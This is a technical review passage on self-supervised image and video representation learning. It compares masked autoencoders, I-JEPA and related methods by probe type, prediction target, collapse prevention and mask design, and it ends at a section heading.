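Most of the evidence that masked autoencoders learn poor features comes from linear probes. Kaiming He and colleagues argued that these probes miss features that are strong but not linear. When they retrained only the last of their encoder's 24 transformer layers, along with the classifier, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. Retraining just the part of that layer that processes each token separately gave 79.1%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored higher than the masked autoencoder under linear probing but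 lower however many layers they retrained. With four layers, it was 2.6 points behind.

This result may mean either that the frozen features already contained the class in a form that a linear layer couldn't extract, or that the retrained layer learned to recognise it from the labels. The retrained layer has about 12.6 million weights, compared with about a million in the linear classifier, so it could learn a good deal from the labels. The comparison with MoCo v3 gives some support to the first explanation. Both methods had the same amount of retraining, so the masked autoencoder's lead must come from its pretraining.

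Later work found a simpler cause for part of the gap. A linear probe takes one list of numbers for the whole image. This is usually the average of the patch features or the output of a class token, an extra token meant to summarise the image. The reconstruction loss never applies to the class token. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that the masked autoencoder's class token draws almost equally on all patches, including irrelevant background, while the class token in contrastive networks draws mainly on a few.

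Replacing the class token with a weighted average of the patches, with weights set by a linear formula, raised a base-size masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from 67.8% to 71.6%, while MoCo v3 stayed at 75.1%. The change adds only 769 trainable parameters to a classifier that already has about 769,000. Poor aggregation of the patches thus accounts for about half of the original 7.3-point gap between the two models. On photographs of bird species, the masked autoencoder's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.9%.

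An attentive probe computes several weighted averages, each of which can focus on a different part of the object. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses one to evaluate CAPI because that model learns no single summary of an image. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares four ways of testing the same networks on ImageNet. One of them, the nearest-neighbour test, requires no training and labels each image according to the labelled images with the most similar features.

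| Test | Masked autoencoder | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 76.1% |
| Linear probe | 67.7% | 77.3% |
| Attentive probe | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.6% | 82.8% |

DINO's lead over the masked autoencoder shrinks from 30 points to 2 as the tests become more flexible, and fine-tuning puts the masked autoencoder ahead. Extra probe capacity does not explain all of this change, because an attentive probe with about 200,000 weights, roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe, still reached 70.3% with the masked autoencoder.

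### Missing information or inaccessible information?

A low linear-probe score therefore doesn't show that the features lack the information. The clearest example comes from birdsong. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) pretrained masked autoencoders on spectrograms, pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. It tested several probes on the same frozen features, using recordings of 21 species. It scored each probe by mean average precision, which is 100 when, for each species, every recording that contains it ranks above those that don't.

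| Probe on the large model | Input | Trainable weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | average of patches | 21,000 | 13.3 |
| One hidden layer | average of patches | 535,000 | 15.2 |
| Attentive | separate patches | 2.1 million | 47.8 |
| Prototypical | separate patches | 430,000 | 50.0 |

The prototypical probe learns 20 typical patterns for each species and finds the patch that best matches each one. It has fewer weights than the probe with a hidden layer but scored more than three times as high. A birdcall occupies a small part of the spectrogram, so averaging mixes it with background noise, and using a more complex classifier afterwards can't undo this. Fine-tuning the whole network reached only 55.3, so the patch features already contained most of what the classifier needed.

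A more flexible probe can score lower than a simpler one. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a nonlinear probe scored 0.525 and a linear one 0.560 on the same features. If several suitable probes fail to detect a property, that is better evidence that the features lack it than if only one fails, but it isn't proof.

In the strict sense, information is missing only if no classifier could identify the class from the features as well as from the image. This is a low bar for an encoder to clear, because one that simply copied the pixels would lose nothing. A more useful experiment measures how much pretraining helps a given probe. Researchers would train a series of probes, from linear to several transformer layers, on the frozen encoder $f$ and on the same encoder with random weights, $f_0$. For a probe $h$ trained on $n$ labelled examples, the gain is

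$$G_h(n)=A_h(f,n)-A_h(f_0,n),$$

where $A$ is accuracy on new images. They would also train the larger probes directly on the image patches.

If the features give a linear probe only a small gain over image patches but give a small attentive probe a large one, the information is present in a less accessible form. If accuracy rises with larger probes but the gain stays near zero, the probes are learning the task themselves. If large probes do worse on the features than on the image patches, even with plentiful labels, the encoder has probably discarded information the task needs. The comparison is stricter with few labels, because a probe has less chance to learn the task from scratch.

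The birdsong experiments come close to this design by applying the same probes to a second base-size encoder, pretrained on general sounds with a different training recipe. The encoder pretrained on birdsong scored 3.7 points higher with the linear probe (13.1 against 9.4) and 11.7 points higher with the attentive probe (43.1 against 31.4). The linear probe therefore missed most of the difference. Measuring the full effect of pretraining would still require an encoder with random weights.

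### Features that survive blur and occlusion

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, give evidence that a masked autoencoder's features contain more than low-level detail. They examined a pretrained model that had never received labels, using ten ImageNet classes that included several dog breeds as well as balloons and mosques. The features of different classes overlapped in the early layers but formed separate clusters around the ninth or tenth of the 12 layers, even for single patches.

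To check this without relying on pictures of clusters, they found the main directions in which each class's patch features vary and measured the angles between classes. The smallest angle between two classes generally grew with depth. Colours are already available in the early layers, so colour alone doesn't easily explain why the classes separate only later. Even in the first layer, the average attention distance was about 80 to 120 pixels in images 224 pixels wide.

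They then fine-tuned the network and blurred its input. Accuracy on the ten classes fell from 89.8% with the mildest blur to 80.8% with the strongest. In another test, they removed the patches that had most influenced the network's prediction. Accuracy remained high with half of the patches gone, and was still 60.8% with 90% gone. A network that depended on fine texture or a few local details should have lost more accuracy.

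The blur and occlusion tests are weaker evidence against a pure shortcut than the class structure found before fine-tuning. The network had already learned from labels when it was tested, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not run the same tests on a network without masked pretraining. Pretraining with 75% of the patches hidden should also make any features less sensitive to missing patches, whatever they represent. Even a feature that recorded only an image's average colour would change little under blur and most occlusion. The network also did poorly on artistic renditions of objects, which change texture but keep the subject recognisable.

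### Diagnosing an imagined model

Suppose a wildlife charity pretrains a masked autoencoder on photographs from 50 fixed cameras. The model's reconstruction error is only 0.20, on a scale where always guessing the average colour gives 1.0. The error is just as low on held-out photographs from the same cameras. But a linear probe identifies the animal only 25% of the time.

The first test should be a better probe, because it needs no new pretraining and might remove the reason for suspicion. The charity's engineers train an attentive probe on the frozen encoder and another on a copy with random weights. If the pretrained encoder scores 65% and the random one 20%, the features contain information about the animals, which averaging had obscured by mixing in the background. The engineers can then keep the model and change the classifier. If the scores are 29% and 24%, pretraining has contributed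 little that this probe can use, and they should look for a shortcut.

The researchers next run interpolation on the same masked photographs. If its error is 0.21, smoothness alone could explain the model's low loss, so they would try pretraining with wider gaps. If the error is 0.45 instead, the model must have some other source of information.

To find out where the leaked information enters, researchers can train a decoder without the encoder's features. If this decoder's error is 0.24, $s$ is 95%, and they should search the decoder's other inputs for a leak. If its error is close to 1.0, the information comes through the encoder.

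Suppose a linear probe of the model's features identifies the camera that took each photograph 98% of the time. This suggests that the model recognises each camera's view and restores the familiar background from memory. Researchers can check this by testing the model on photographs from a new camera. If the reconstruction error stays near 0.20, the model doesn't depend on familiar backgrounds, and they need to look for another shortcut. If the error rises to 0.50, the model probably does depend on them, although the new site may also be harder to reconstruct, for example because its vegetation is denser.

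For the last test, the engineers pretrain the model again but exclude from the loss every patch that looks the same in the camera's other photographs, so restoring the background no longer lowers the loss. If the attentive probe's accuracy rises from 29% to 55%, the familiar backgrounds caused much of the features' weakness. If it stays at 29%, the original model did use the shortcut, but something else is limiting the features, such as too small a network or too few photographs of animals.

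## Does predicting learned features instead of raw input help?

A network trained to predict pixels lowers its loss with every detail it gets right, whether or not the detail is useful. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, filling in the brown of the coat and the shading of the grass both lower the loss, although neither does much to identify the dog. Because such detail accounts for much of the pixel variance, it can also displace more useful information when the encoder has limited capacity. Researchers have therefore tried prediction targets that omit some of this detail.

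### Tokens, edges and smoothed pixels

BEiT (Bao et al., 2021) hides some patches of an image and predicts a code for each one, as BERT predicts missing words. The codes come from a separate network, the tokenizer, which assigns each patch one entry from a fixed visual vocabulary. Two patches of fur that differ in a few hairs may share a code, in which case the model doesn't have to predict the difference. But the tokenizer itself learned by reconstructing pixels, so its codes aren't guaranteed to correspond to objects.

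Kaiming He and colleagues tested BEiT's codes as a target for their masked autoencoder. The table gives results for the large network. "Rescaled pixels" are pixels adjusted by the mean and spread of their own patch. The last two columns show results from longer pretraining.

| Target | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, longer pretraining | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 73.5% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 52.8 |
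| Rescaled pixels | 73.9% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 53.3 |
| Visual codes | 71.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 53.2 |

Predicting the tokenizer's codes gave better results after fine-tuning than predicting plain pixels, but rescaling the pixels gave the same benefit and better linear probing results. Rescaling also took much less computation, because the tokenizer had to be trained separately on 250 million images, and running it takes about 40% as much computation as running the large encoder.

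The BEiT paper reported the opposite, with accuracy falling by 1.8 points when the model predicted pixels. When He and colleagues ran BEiT's software with a large network, they saw the same effect: accuracy was 85.2% with codes and 83.5% with pixels. The best target therefore depends on the rest of the design. BEiT has no separate decoder, so its encoder's last layers must produce the target themselves, which may do more harm when the target is pixels. The missing decoder can't be the whole explanation, because the masked autoencoder's fine-tuned accuracy hardly fell when its decoder had only one layer.

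MaskFeat (Wei et al., 2021) has the model predict histograms of oriented gradients, a standard description of edges from the 2000s that needs no training. For each small cell of the image, a program measures the steepness and direction of the brightness change at every pixel, adds up the steepness for each range of directions, and divides by the local contrast. Brightening the whole cell leaves the histogram unchanged, because it depends only on differences between pixels. A model can't predict this target by getting the average colour right, but it can still do well by extending a line across the gap.

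PixMIM (2023) keeps pixels as the target but first filters out the finest detail. It also crops the training photographs less severely, so its gains don't all come from the smoother target. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, predicting only the largest principal components of each patch lowered accuracy, both in linear probing and, by 0.3 points, after fine-tuning. They concluded that fine detail is useful in their method, based on this result and on the benefit of rescaling, which strengthens local contrast.

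### One I-JEPA training step

The other way to remove detail is to let a network learn what to leave out. In 2022, Baevski and colleagues introduced data2vec, a method for images, speech and text that predicts features computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It averages the features from several of the copy's last layers to get the target for each hidden patch. I-JEPA, a related method from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023), uses only the copy's final output.

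A training step starts with a photograph divided into 196 patches. The program randomly picks four rectangles to predict, which may overlap. Each covers 15% to 20% of the image, or about 29 to 39 patches. The program then picks a large square covering at least 85% of the image and removes from it every patch that falls inside any of the rectangles. The patches left in the square are the context, which the program makes the same size for all photographs on one processor. On average, the context contains about a quarter of the photograph's patches.

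The context encoder processes only the context. Its slowly updated copy, the target encoder, processes the whole photograph and gives each patch a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the large network). The program keeps the lists for the patches in the four rectangles as targets. A smaller transformer, the predictor, receives the context features and one mask token for each patch of a rectangle, marked with its position. It predicts the features of those patches, and repeats this for each rectangle. The loss is

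$$\mathcal{L}=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert\hat{s}_j-s_j\rVert^2,$$

where $B_i$ is the set of patches in rectangle $i$, $s_j$ is the target for patch $j$ and $\hat{s}_j$ is the prediction.

Gradient descent then changes the weights of the context encoder and the predictor. It leaves the target encoder alone, a measure known as a stopped gradient. The target encoder's weights $\bar\theta$ instead move a little towards the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

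$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta .$$

The value of $m$ rises from 0.996 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At 0.996, half of what the target encoder contains comes from roughly the last 173 steps. After pretraining, Assran and colleagues discard the predictor and use the target encoder for other tasks.

The target encoder processes the complete photograph before the program cuts out the rectangles, so a patch of a dog's ear can have features that reflect the rest of the dog. When Assran and colleagues cut out the rectangles before encoding, accuracy with 1% of the ImageNet labels fell from 67.3% to 56.1%.

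V-JEPA (2024) applies the same procedure to video. It hides blocks that extend through time and measures the absolute difference between predicted and target features instead of the squared difference.

### Targets that are too easy

Unlike pixels, I-JEPA's targets change as the encoder changes, so the system can also lower its loss by making the targets easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every patch of every photograph the same features, and the predictor reaches zero loss by always outputting those features.

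A milder failure is possible even when the features keep varying. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between the visible and hidden parts of an image. The best linear prediction then has a mean squared error of $1-\rho^2$. If the correlation is 0.95 for lighting and 0.8 for the kind of animal, the errors are about 0.10 and 0.36, so an encoder that can keep only one feature gets a lower loss by encoding the lighting rather than the animal. This loss favours the features most alike across the image, where pixel prediction favours those with high variance, but a feature can have either property without being meaningful.

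Real networks can also take shortcuts when they predict learned features. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring patches have highly correlated features, especially deep in the network, and that models use this as a shortcut when a target patch is next to a visible one. This is one reason latent prediction needs large masked blocks.

### Stopped gradients and moving averages

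Without a stopped gradient, training would move the predictions and targets towards each other, and the quickest way to do that is to shrink both. With the gradient stopped, the predictor has to match targets that it can't influence directly. Even an untrained encoder gives different patches different features, so at first the network can only lower its loss by learning to tell the patches apart. The moving average keeps the targets from changing much before the network has had time to learn this.

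Collapse still has zero loss, so the formula doesn't rule it out. Training tends to avoid it, but researchers can explain why only in simplified settings. Lowe and colleagues trained a small network for 1,200 passes over ImageNet with the final layer as the only target. After about 200 passes, accuracy on a nearest-neighbour test started to fall and the features occupied fewer and fewer dimensions. The same network kept improving when it predicted pixels.

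In another experiment, a masked autoencoder predicted a hidden layer of a slowly updated copy of itself instead of pixels. Training collapsed completely when that layer was the fourth or deeper. Predicting pixels as well prevented the collapse, as did using a block mask instead of a scattered one.

The loss is also hard to interpret when the targets change during training. If the encoder learns richer features, they may be harder to predict, and the loss can rise while the model improves. *Rethinking JEPA* calls the loss of such methods a poor proxy for feature quality. A low loss can thus still go with poor features in latent prediction, which may be worse than predicting pixels in this respect.

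### A penalty against collapse

Another approach adds a term to the loss that is large when features collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, push the features of a batch of images towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. To check this cheaply, the method picks random directions and looks at the cloud along one direction at a time. For a direction $u$ and features $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the penalty is proportional to

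$$\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,i t\,u^{\top}z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt .$$

The sum is the characteristic function of the features along $u$, a curve that fully determines their distribution in that direction. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, and $w(t)$ gives less weight to large $t$. If all the features are identical, the sum has size 1 for every $t$ while the second term falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so the penalty is large. If the features vary in only a few dimensions, their spread is too narrow along most random directions, which the penalty also detects. The method draws new directions at every step, and as few as 16 per step worked in a test on synthetic data.

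With this penalty, Balestriero and LeCun could drop the predictor, the stopped gradient and the moving average. About 50 networks trained without collapsing, and a very large transformer reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with linear probing. The loss also became a useful indicator of later accuracy. Across training runs with different settings, the rank correlation between the two was about 85%, and close to 99% after a correction for the weight of the penalty.

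These experiments compared crops of different sizes from a photograph instead of predicting masked patches, so it is uncertain whether the loss would be as informative in I-JEPA. The penalty also controls only how the features are distributed. The proof that an even spread is best for linear probes compares sets of features that contain the same information. An encoder could satisfy the penalty with evenly spread features for lighting and texture. The penalty prevents collapse, but the features' usefulness still depends on the prediction task.

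### Which features does latent prediction favour?

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, studied this question in deep linear networks, where they could analyze training mathematically. They chose a setting where pixel prediction and latent prediction learn similar features, and found that latent prediction is biased towards "high-influence" features, those with large regression coefficients. A regression coefficient is how much the best prediction of the hidden part changes when the visible part changes by one unit.

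For example, a coarse texture might have variance 10 in each part of an image and a covariance of 5 between the visible and hidden parts, so its coefficient is 5/10, or 0.5. An outline might have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, so its coefficient is 0.9. Using the texture lowers the squared pixel error by 5²/10, or 2.5, compared with 0.81 for the outline. Pixel prediction therefore gains more from the texture, even though only half of the texture's value in one part carries over to the other on average. A bias towards large coefficients favours the outline instead.

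The analysis gives some support to the claim that latent prediction avoids noisy detail, but it covers only linear networks. A bias against noise also does not necessarily favor objects, since a lamp that brightens the whole scene equally has a coefficient of 1, the highest in this example.

### Pixels and features in the same network

Assran and colleagues' most striking result comes from changing only the target's type in I-JEPA. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, a linear probe reached 66.9% after latent prediction and 40.7% after pixel prediction, even though the pixel version trained for longer. The pixel version was a poor competitor, though. He and colleagues' masked autoencoder, which has a recipe designed for pixels, reached 67.1% with the same labels and a network of the same size, against 69.4% for I-JEPA. (Each method used fine-tuning or linear probing, whichever suited it better.)

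The advantage also varied with the task. In linear probing with a larger network, I-JEPA beat the masked autoencoder by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by almost 15 on a dataset of plant and animal species. The two tied at judging distances in simple computer-generated scenes, and the masked autoencoder was better at counting the objects in them (90.5% against 86.7%). After full fine-tuning at high resolution, the masked autoencoder scored 87.8% on ImageNet against I-JEPA's 87.1%. I-JEPA needed less than a fifth as many passes over the data, a practical advantage even where its features are no better.

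Lowe and colleagues compared the methods again and added their own, Bootleg, which predicts several of the target encoder's layers at once, usually the first and then every fourth. Early layers stay close to the image, which should make collapse less likely, and later ones are more abstract. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with frozen encoders.

| Network and probe | Masked autoencoder | I-JEPA | Bootleg |
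|---|---|---|---|
| Small, linear | 49.8% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| Small, attentive | 66.4% | 61.9% | 75.3% |
| Base, linear | 67.2% | 67.0% | 76.7% |
| Base, attentive | 76.0% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Large, linear | 75.5% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Large, attentive | 79.5% | 72.3% | 80.6% |

I-JEPA's large network scored 68.4% in the retest, while Assran and colleagues had reported 77.5% for the same size. They had also tried joining the features of the last four layers and kept the better result, which may explain part of the difference. The retest with the large network did not reproduce their ranking of I-JEPA above the masked autoencoder.

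Bootleg beats the masked autoencoder at every size, but with an attentive probe its lead shrinks from 8.9 points for the small network to 3.2 for the base network and 1.1 for the large one. A large network may have enough capacity to store both the detail needed to predict pixels and the information needed for recognition. The masked autoencoders also trained for longer, up to 1,600 passes over the data compared with 600 for Bootleg.

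The cleanest test used the small network and changed little besides the target. With an attentive probe, accuracy was 66.7% for pixels, 73.9% for the final layer alone and 74.4% for four layers. When a linear classifier labeled every pixel of a scene, the scores were 17.7, 25.2 and 26.6. Predicting features clearly helped here. But with I-JEPA's original recipe, predicting the final layer alone had given only 62.3%, less than predicting pixels gave with the new recipe. Improving the masks, the predictor and other settings therefore raised accuracy more than switching from pixels to features did.

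How the layers are combined also matters. Averaging the last ten layers, as data2vec does, gave 59.9%, while predicting the same ten layers separately gave 73.4%. An average can hide what distinguishes an early layer from a late one. Lowe and colleagues gained only about two points from a similar change within data2vec's own recipe.

### A frozen teacher trained on pixels

Collapse is impossible if the targets never change. *Rethinking JEPA* describes SALT, a two-stage method for video that uses fixed targets. In the first stage, a teacher network learns to reconstruct the pixels of masked clips. The second stage freezes the teacher and trains a new student network to predict the teacher's features for the masked parts. The student has the same loss as V-JEPA, but SALT needs no moving average.

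The next table compares large networks trained on the same 3.6 million videos. V-JEPA 2 is a later version of V-JEPA with updated settings. All scores come from attentive probes on frozen encoders, and the average also includes three other video datasets.

| Method | ImageNet | Kinetics | Something-Something | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 73.7% | 73.3% | 68.4% | 79.6% |
| Pixel reconstruction only | 75.5% | 70.4% | 66.2% | 77.3% |
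| SALT student | 79.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 81.9% |

Pixel reconstruction beat V-JEPA 2 on still photographs and lost on the video datasets. The student, which learned entirely from a pixel-trained teacher, did better than both. This is evidence against the view that pixel reconstruction leaves an encoder with only low-level features. The result also supports latent prediction as a second step, since the student scored 4.6 points higher than a network trained on pixels alone.

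A stronger teacher did not reliably produce a better student. A 2-billion-weight student did better with a 300-million-weight teacher than with a 2-billion-weight one. With a fixed budget of 240,000 training steps, the best split was 40,000 for the teacher and 200,000 for the student. *Rethinking JEPA* does not explain what makes a good teacher, and neither the teacher's reconstruction loss nor the number of dimensions its features occupied predicted the student's accuracy. Among students of the same teacher, however, the student's own loss closely predicted its accuracy ($R^2=0.95$), as expected with a fixed target.

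The moving teacher kept a small advantage in one test, which paired a physically possible video with an impossible one and checked whether the impossible one caused the larger prediction error. With the large network, V-JEPA 2, which uses the moving teacher, averaged 69.1% and SALT averaged 66.1%. The differences at two other sizes were smaller but in the same direction.

### Where pixels match or beat features

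How much pixel detail matters depends on the task. Estimating how far away a surface is requires exact edges and shading, which a classifier can often ignore. In late 2025, Lihe Yang and colleagues tested pixel reconstruction at scale with Pixio, a masked autoencoder with larger masked blocks, a deeper decoder and several class tokens, trained on 2 billion images from the web. They compared a 631-million-weight version, distilled from a 5.4-billion-weight model, with an 841-million-weight version of DINOv3, which, like its predecessor DINO, learns without pixel targets.

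| Task | Original masked autoencoder | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, indoors (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Depth error, driving (lower is better) | 2.740 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| 3D points placed accurately, from two indoor photographs | 63.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelling every pixel, everyday scenes | 35.2 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Labelling every pixel, satellite images | 47.6 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
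| Robot control | – | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Pixio beats DINOv3 on tasks where geometry matters and roughly matches it at labelling pixels. However, when both networks were trained to estimate depth on synthetic scenes and tested on unfamiliar ones, DINOv3 was slightly better on driving images and had a much lower error on an animated film.

These results depended on Pixio's changes to the masked autoencoder as well as on more data. When both were trained on the same 2 billion images, the original reached 37.9% on a nearest-neighbour test with ImageNet, and a version with Pixio's changes reached 59.5%. In a separate experiment, using four class tokens instead of one raised accuracy on this test from 63.3% to 75.1%, which is further evidence that pixel-trained models summarise images poorly.

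Selecting images also helped. Lihe Yang and colleagues used an early model's reconstruction loss to choose them, so an image with a loss of 0.3, for example, had a 30% chance of being kept. This removed many product photographs on plain backgrounds, which a model can fill in easily and learns little from. Together with a filter that removed pages of text, this selection raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 54.2% to 59.5% and cut the indoor depth error from 0.351 to 0.321.

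DINOv3 still classifies ImageNet photographs better with a linear probe, but the gap narrows considerably after fine-tuning just the last layer of each encoder. The comparison somewhat favours DINOv3, because ImageNet photographs made up about 10% of its training data, while Lihe Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any in theirs.

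## Which masks make low-level guessing fail?

Pixel prediction and latent prediction seem to need opposite masks. Kaiming He and colleagues got their best masked autoencoder by hiding scattered patches, and linear-probing accuracy fell by almost 10 points when they hid the same share of the image in large blocks. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports the reverse for I-JEPA, which predicts learned features. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, a base-size network scored 54.2% when it predicted four large blocks and only 17.6% when it predicted scattered patches.

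The four-block mask worked better than the scattered mask but showed the encoder fewer patches, about 25% compared with 40%. Making the masked area large and connected was not enough. Masking a single block covering 60% of the image gave 20.2%, and predicting three quarters of the image from the remaining quarter gave 15.5%.

Assran and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Accuracy fell to 42.4% when the smallest target blocks covered 12.5% of the image instead of 15%, and to 38.9% when all of them covered 20–25%. It fell to 31.2% when the visible region could be much smaller, and to 9.0% with one target block instead of four. They concluded that targets should be large and that the visible patches should be informative and spread out. This advice fits the results, but it doesn't specify how large the targets should be or how to choose a mask for video or sound.

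### Distance to the nearest visible pixel

*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple way to measure masks when the targets are pixels, which is to take the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. In an isolated square hole, this distance is a sixth of the square's width, or about 3 pixels for a 16-pixel patch and 11 for a 64-pixel square. In a long strip, it is a quarter of the strip's height, so a strip 16 pixels tall has an average distance of 4 pixels, however long it is.

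Hiding larger squares or more of the image increases the average distance from hidden pixels to the nearest visible ones. In experiments by Zhenda Xie and colleagues, raising the masking ratio from 40% to 80% with 4-pixel squares improved fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy only from 81.9% to 82.1%. With 32-pixel squares, accuracy was at least 82.7% at every ratio from 10% to 70% and peaked at 83.0%. Squares of 64 pixels gave 82.6%. Across all the masks they tested, average distances of 10 to 20 pixels gave the best results. They suggest that the network learns too many short-range connections at shorter distances, and that the task is too difficult at longer ones. As with the grid masks in He and colleagues' experiments, the smallest squares gave the most detailed reconstructions and some of the worst features.

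*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports the same best range, but networks trained in that range had a small average attention distance, meaning that they relied mostly on nearby parts of the image. Good masks therefore don't work simply by forcing a network to use more distant parts. The distance measure also doesn't explain why I-JEPA's accuracy tripled with the right mask, since all these accuracies lie within about a point of each other.

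### A pattern must fit inside the hole

Xie and Alanwar offer an explanation based on what the visible pixels can determine. Any image is a sum of simple square patterns of different sizes, called Haar wavelets. A 64-pixel pattern, for instance, might be light on its left half and dark on its right, and its strength at each place depends on the image. In 512 ImageNet photographs, patterns at least 32 pixels wide accounted for about 70% of the variation, and those 128 pixels wide alone accounted for 32%.

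Suppose one of these patterns, $\psi$, lies entirely inside a hole. Adding any amount $c$ of it to the image $x$ changes only hidden pixels, so the visible part stays the same:

$$P_C(x+c\,\psi)=P_C\,x\quad\text{for every } c,$$

where $P_C$ keeps the visible pixels and discards the rest. The visible pixels alone therefore say nothing about how strong the pattern is. An algorithm that assumes smoothness will leave it out, whereas a model that recognises a dog's body beside the hole might infer that the dark shape of a head belongs there. If the pattern's square sticks out of the hole, its visible part gives the smoothing algorithm something to go on.

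Whether low-level guessing fails therefore depends on the largest square that fits inside the hole. A strip one patch tall can cover as much of the image as a block and be just as connected, but the largest square that fits inside it is only 16 pixels wide.

### Scoring a mask

Xie and Alanwar turn this into a score, $\nu$, that a program can compute from the mask alone in about a millisecond. It slides square windows of 32, 64 and 128 pixels over the grid of patches and counts how many of those that touch a target contain no visible patch:

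$$\nu=\sum_{s\in\{32,64,128\}}w_s\,\frac{\text{windows of width } s \text{ that touch a target and contain no visible patch}}{\text{windows of width } s \text{ that touch a target}} .$$

The weights $w_s$ are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, proportional to the variation in photographs at each pattern size. The score excludes smaller patterns because they fit inside a single patch, so every mask hides them.

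Take a grid of 8 by 8 patches with 16 of them hidden. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, so the windows are 2, 4 and 8 patches wide. If the hidden patches form one block of 4 by 4 in the centre, 25 of the smallest windows touch the block and 9 lie entirely inside it. All 25 of the medium windows touch it, and one fits exactly. The largest window covers the whole grid, so it contains visible patches. The score is

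$$0.24\times\tfrac{9}{25}+0.30\times\tfrac{1}{25}+0.46\times 0\approx 0.098 .$$

If the same 16 patches form two separate rows, even the smallest window doesn't fit, and the score is 0. If they form four separate 2-by-2 squares, each square contains one small window, out of 36 that touch the squares, and the score is about 0.027.

If a scattered mask hides each patch with probability $p$, it completely hides a window $m$ patches wide with probability $p^{m^2}$. At a masking ratio of 75%, this probability is 32% for the smallest window, 1% for the medium one and practically zero for the largest. The score is about 0.015 when half the patches are hidden, 0.078 at 75% and 0.212 at 90%, so a high masking ratio creates some large holes even when the hidden patches are scattered.

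### Eight masks that hide the same amount

To test the explanation, Xie and Alanwar trained a small I-JEPA network on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs with eight kinds of mask. Every mask left 76 of the 196 patches visible, made 92 the prediction targets, and hid the other 28, which the network did not have to predict. The masks differed only in how these patches were arranged. They usually trained each version twice, from different random starting weights. The table gives linear-probing accuracy for these networks and for a second set that predicted pixels with the same masks.

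| Arrangement of the targets | Score $\nu$ | Latent target | Pixel target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch tall | 0.02 | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Evenly spread patches | 0.02 | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 0.10 | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| Quarters of the image | 0.31 | 57.0% | 55.5% |
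| One block | 0.35 | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Strips are the most informative case because they are large and connected, like blocks, but scored 24 points lower than four blocks and about the same as random patches. This is evidence against the explanation that I-JEPA needs large connected targets. A standard smoothing algorithm, run on similar masks without any training, also had similar results for strips and random patches. Its squared error was nearly equal for those two and about 2.2 times as high for four blocks as for random patches.

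When Xie and Alanwar trained a linear layer to predict each patch's pixels from its features, the predictions were less accurate for encoders trained with blocks, a harder mask, than for those trained with scattered patches. Most of the networks held about the same amount of pixel detail after 100 passes over the data. Over the next 200 passes, the networks trained with blocks lost some of it, while those trained with scattered patches kept it. The theory doesn't explain the results for strips, whose encoders held less pixel detail than those trained with the other low-scoring masks but were no better at recognition.

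### Moving the blocks

Blocks and scattered patches differ in many ways, so Xie and Alanwar also compared masks of a single kind. For each photograph, the program drew 16 possible placements of four blocks. One network always trained on the placement with the highest score and another on the placement with the lowest. In all five pairs of runs, the high-scoring placements gave better accuracy, by 3.1 to 9.0 points and by 6.5 on average. Most of this difference came from the lowest-scoring placements, which lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points compared with random placement. The highest-scoring placements raised it by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

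Placements with a high score also tend to have a larger average distance to the nearest visible pixel. Across 22 versions of the mask, $\nu$ and this older measure predicted accuracy equally well, each with a rank correlation of 0.77. To separate the two measures, Xie and Alanwar collected two sets of about 19,000 masks with the same average distance and the same largest square, but average scores of 0.154 and 0.197. Before training, they predicted that the higher-scoring set would lead by three or four points. It reached 64.1%, against 56.7% for the other.

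This supports the score over the distance measure, though the evidence comes from only a few runs. One of the three runs with low-scoring masks collapsed, which left two for comparison. The high-scoring masks also had fewer targets next to a visible patch. When the number of hidden patches is fixed, high scores and fewer such targets almost always go together, so the test doesn't show which one helped.

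### Why latent targets are more sensitive

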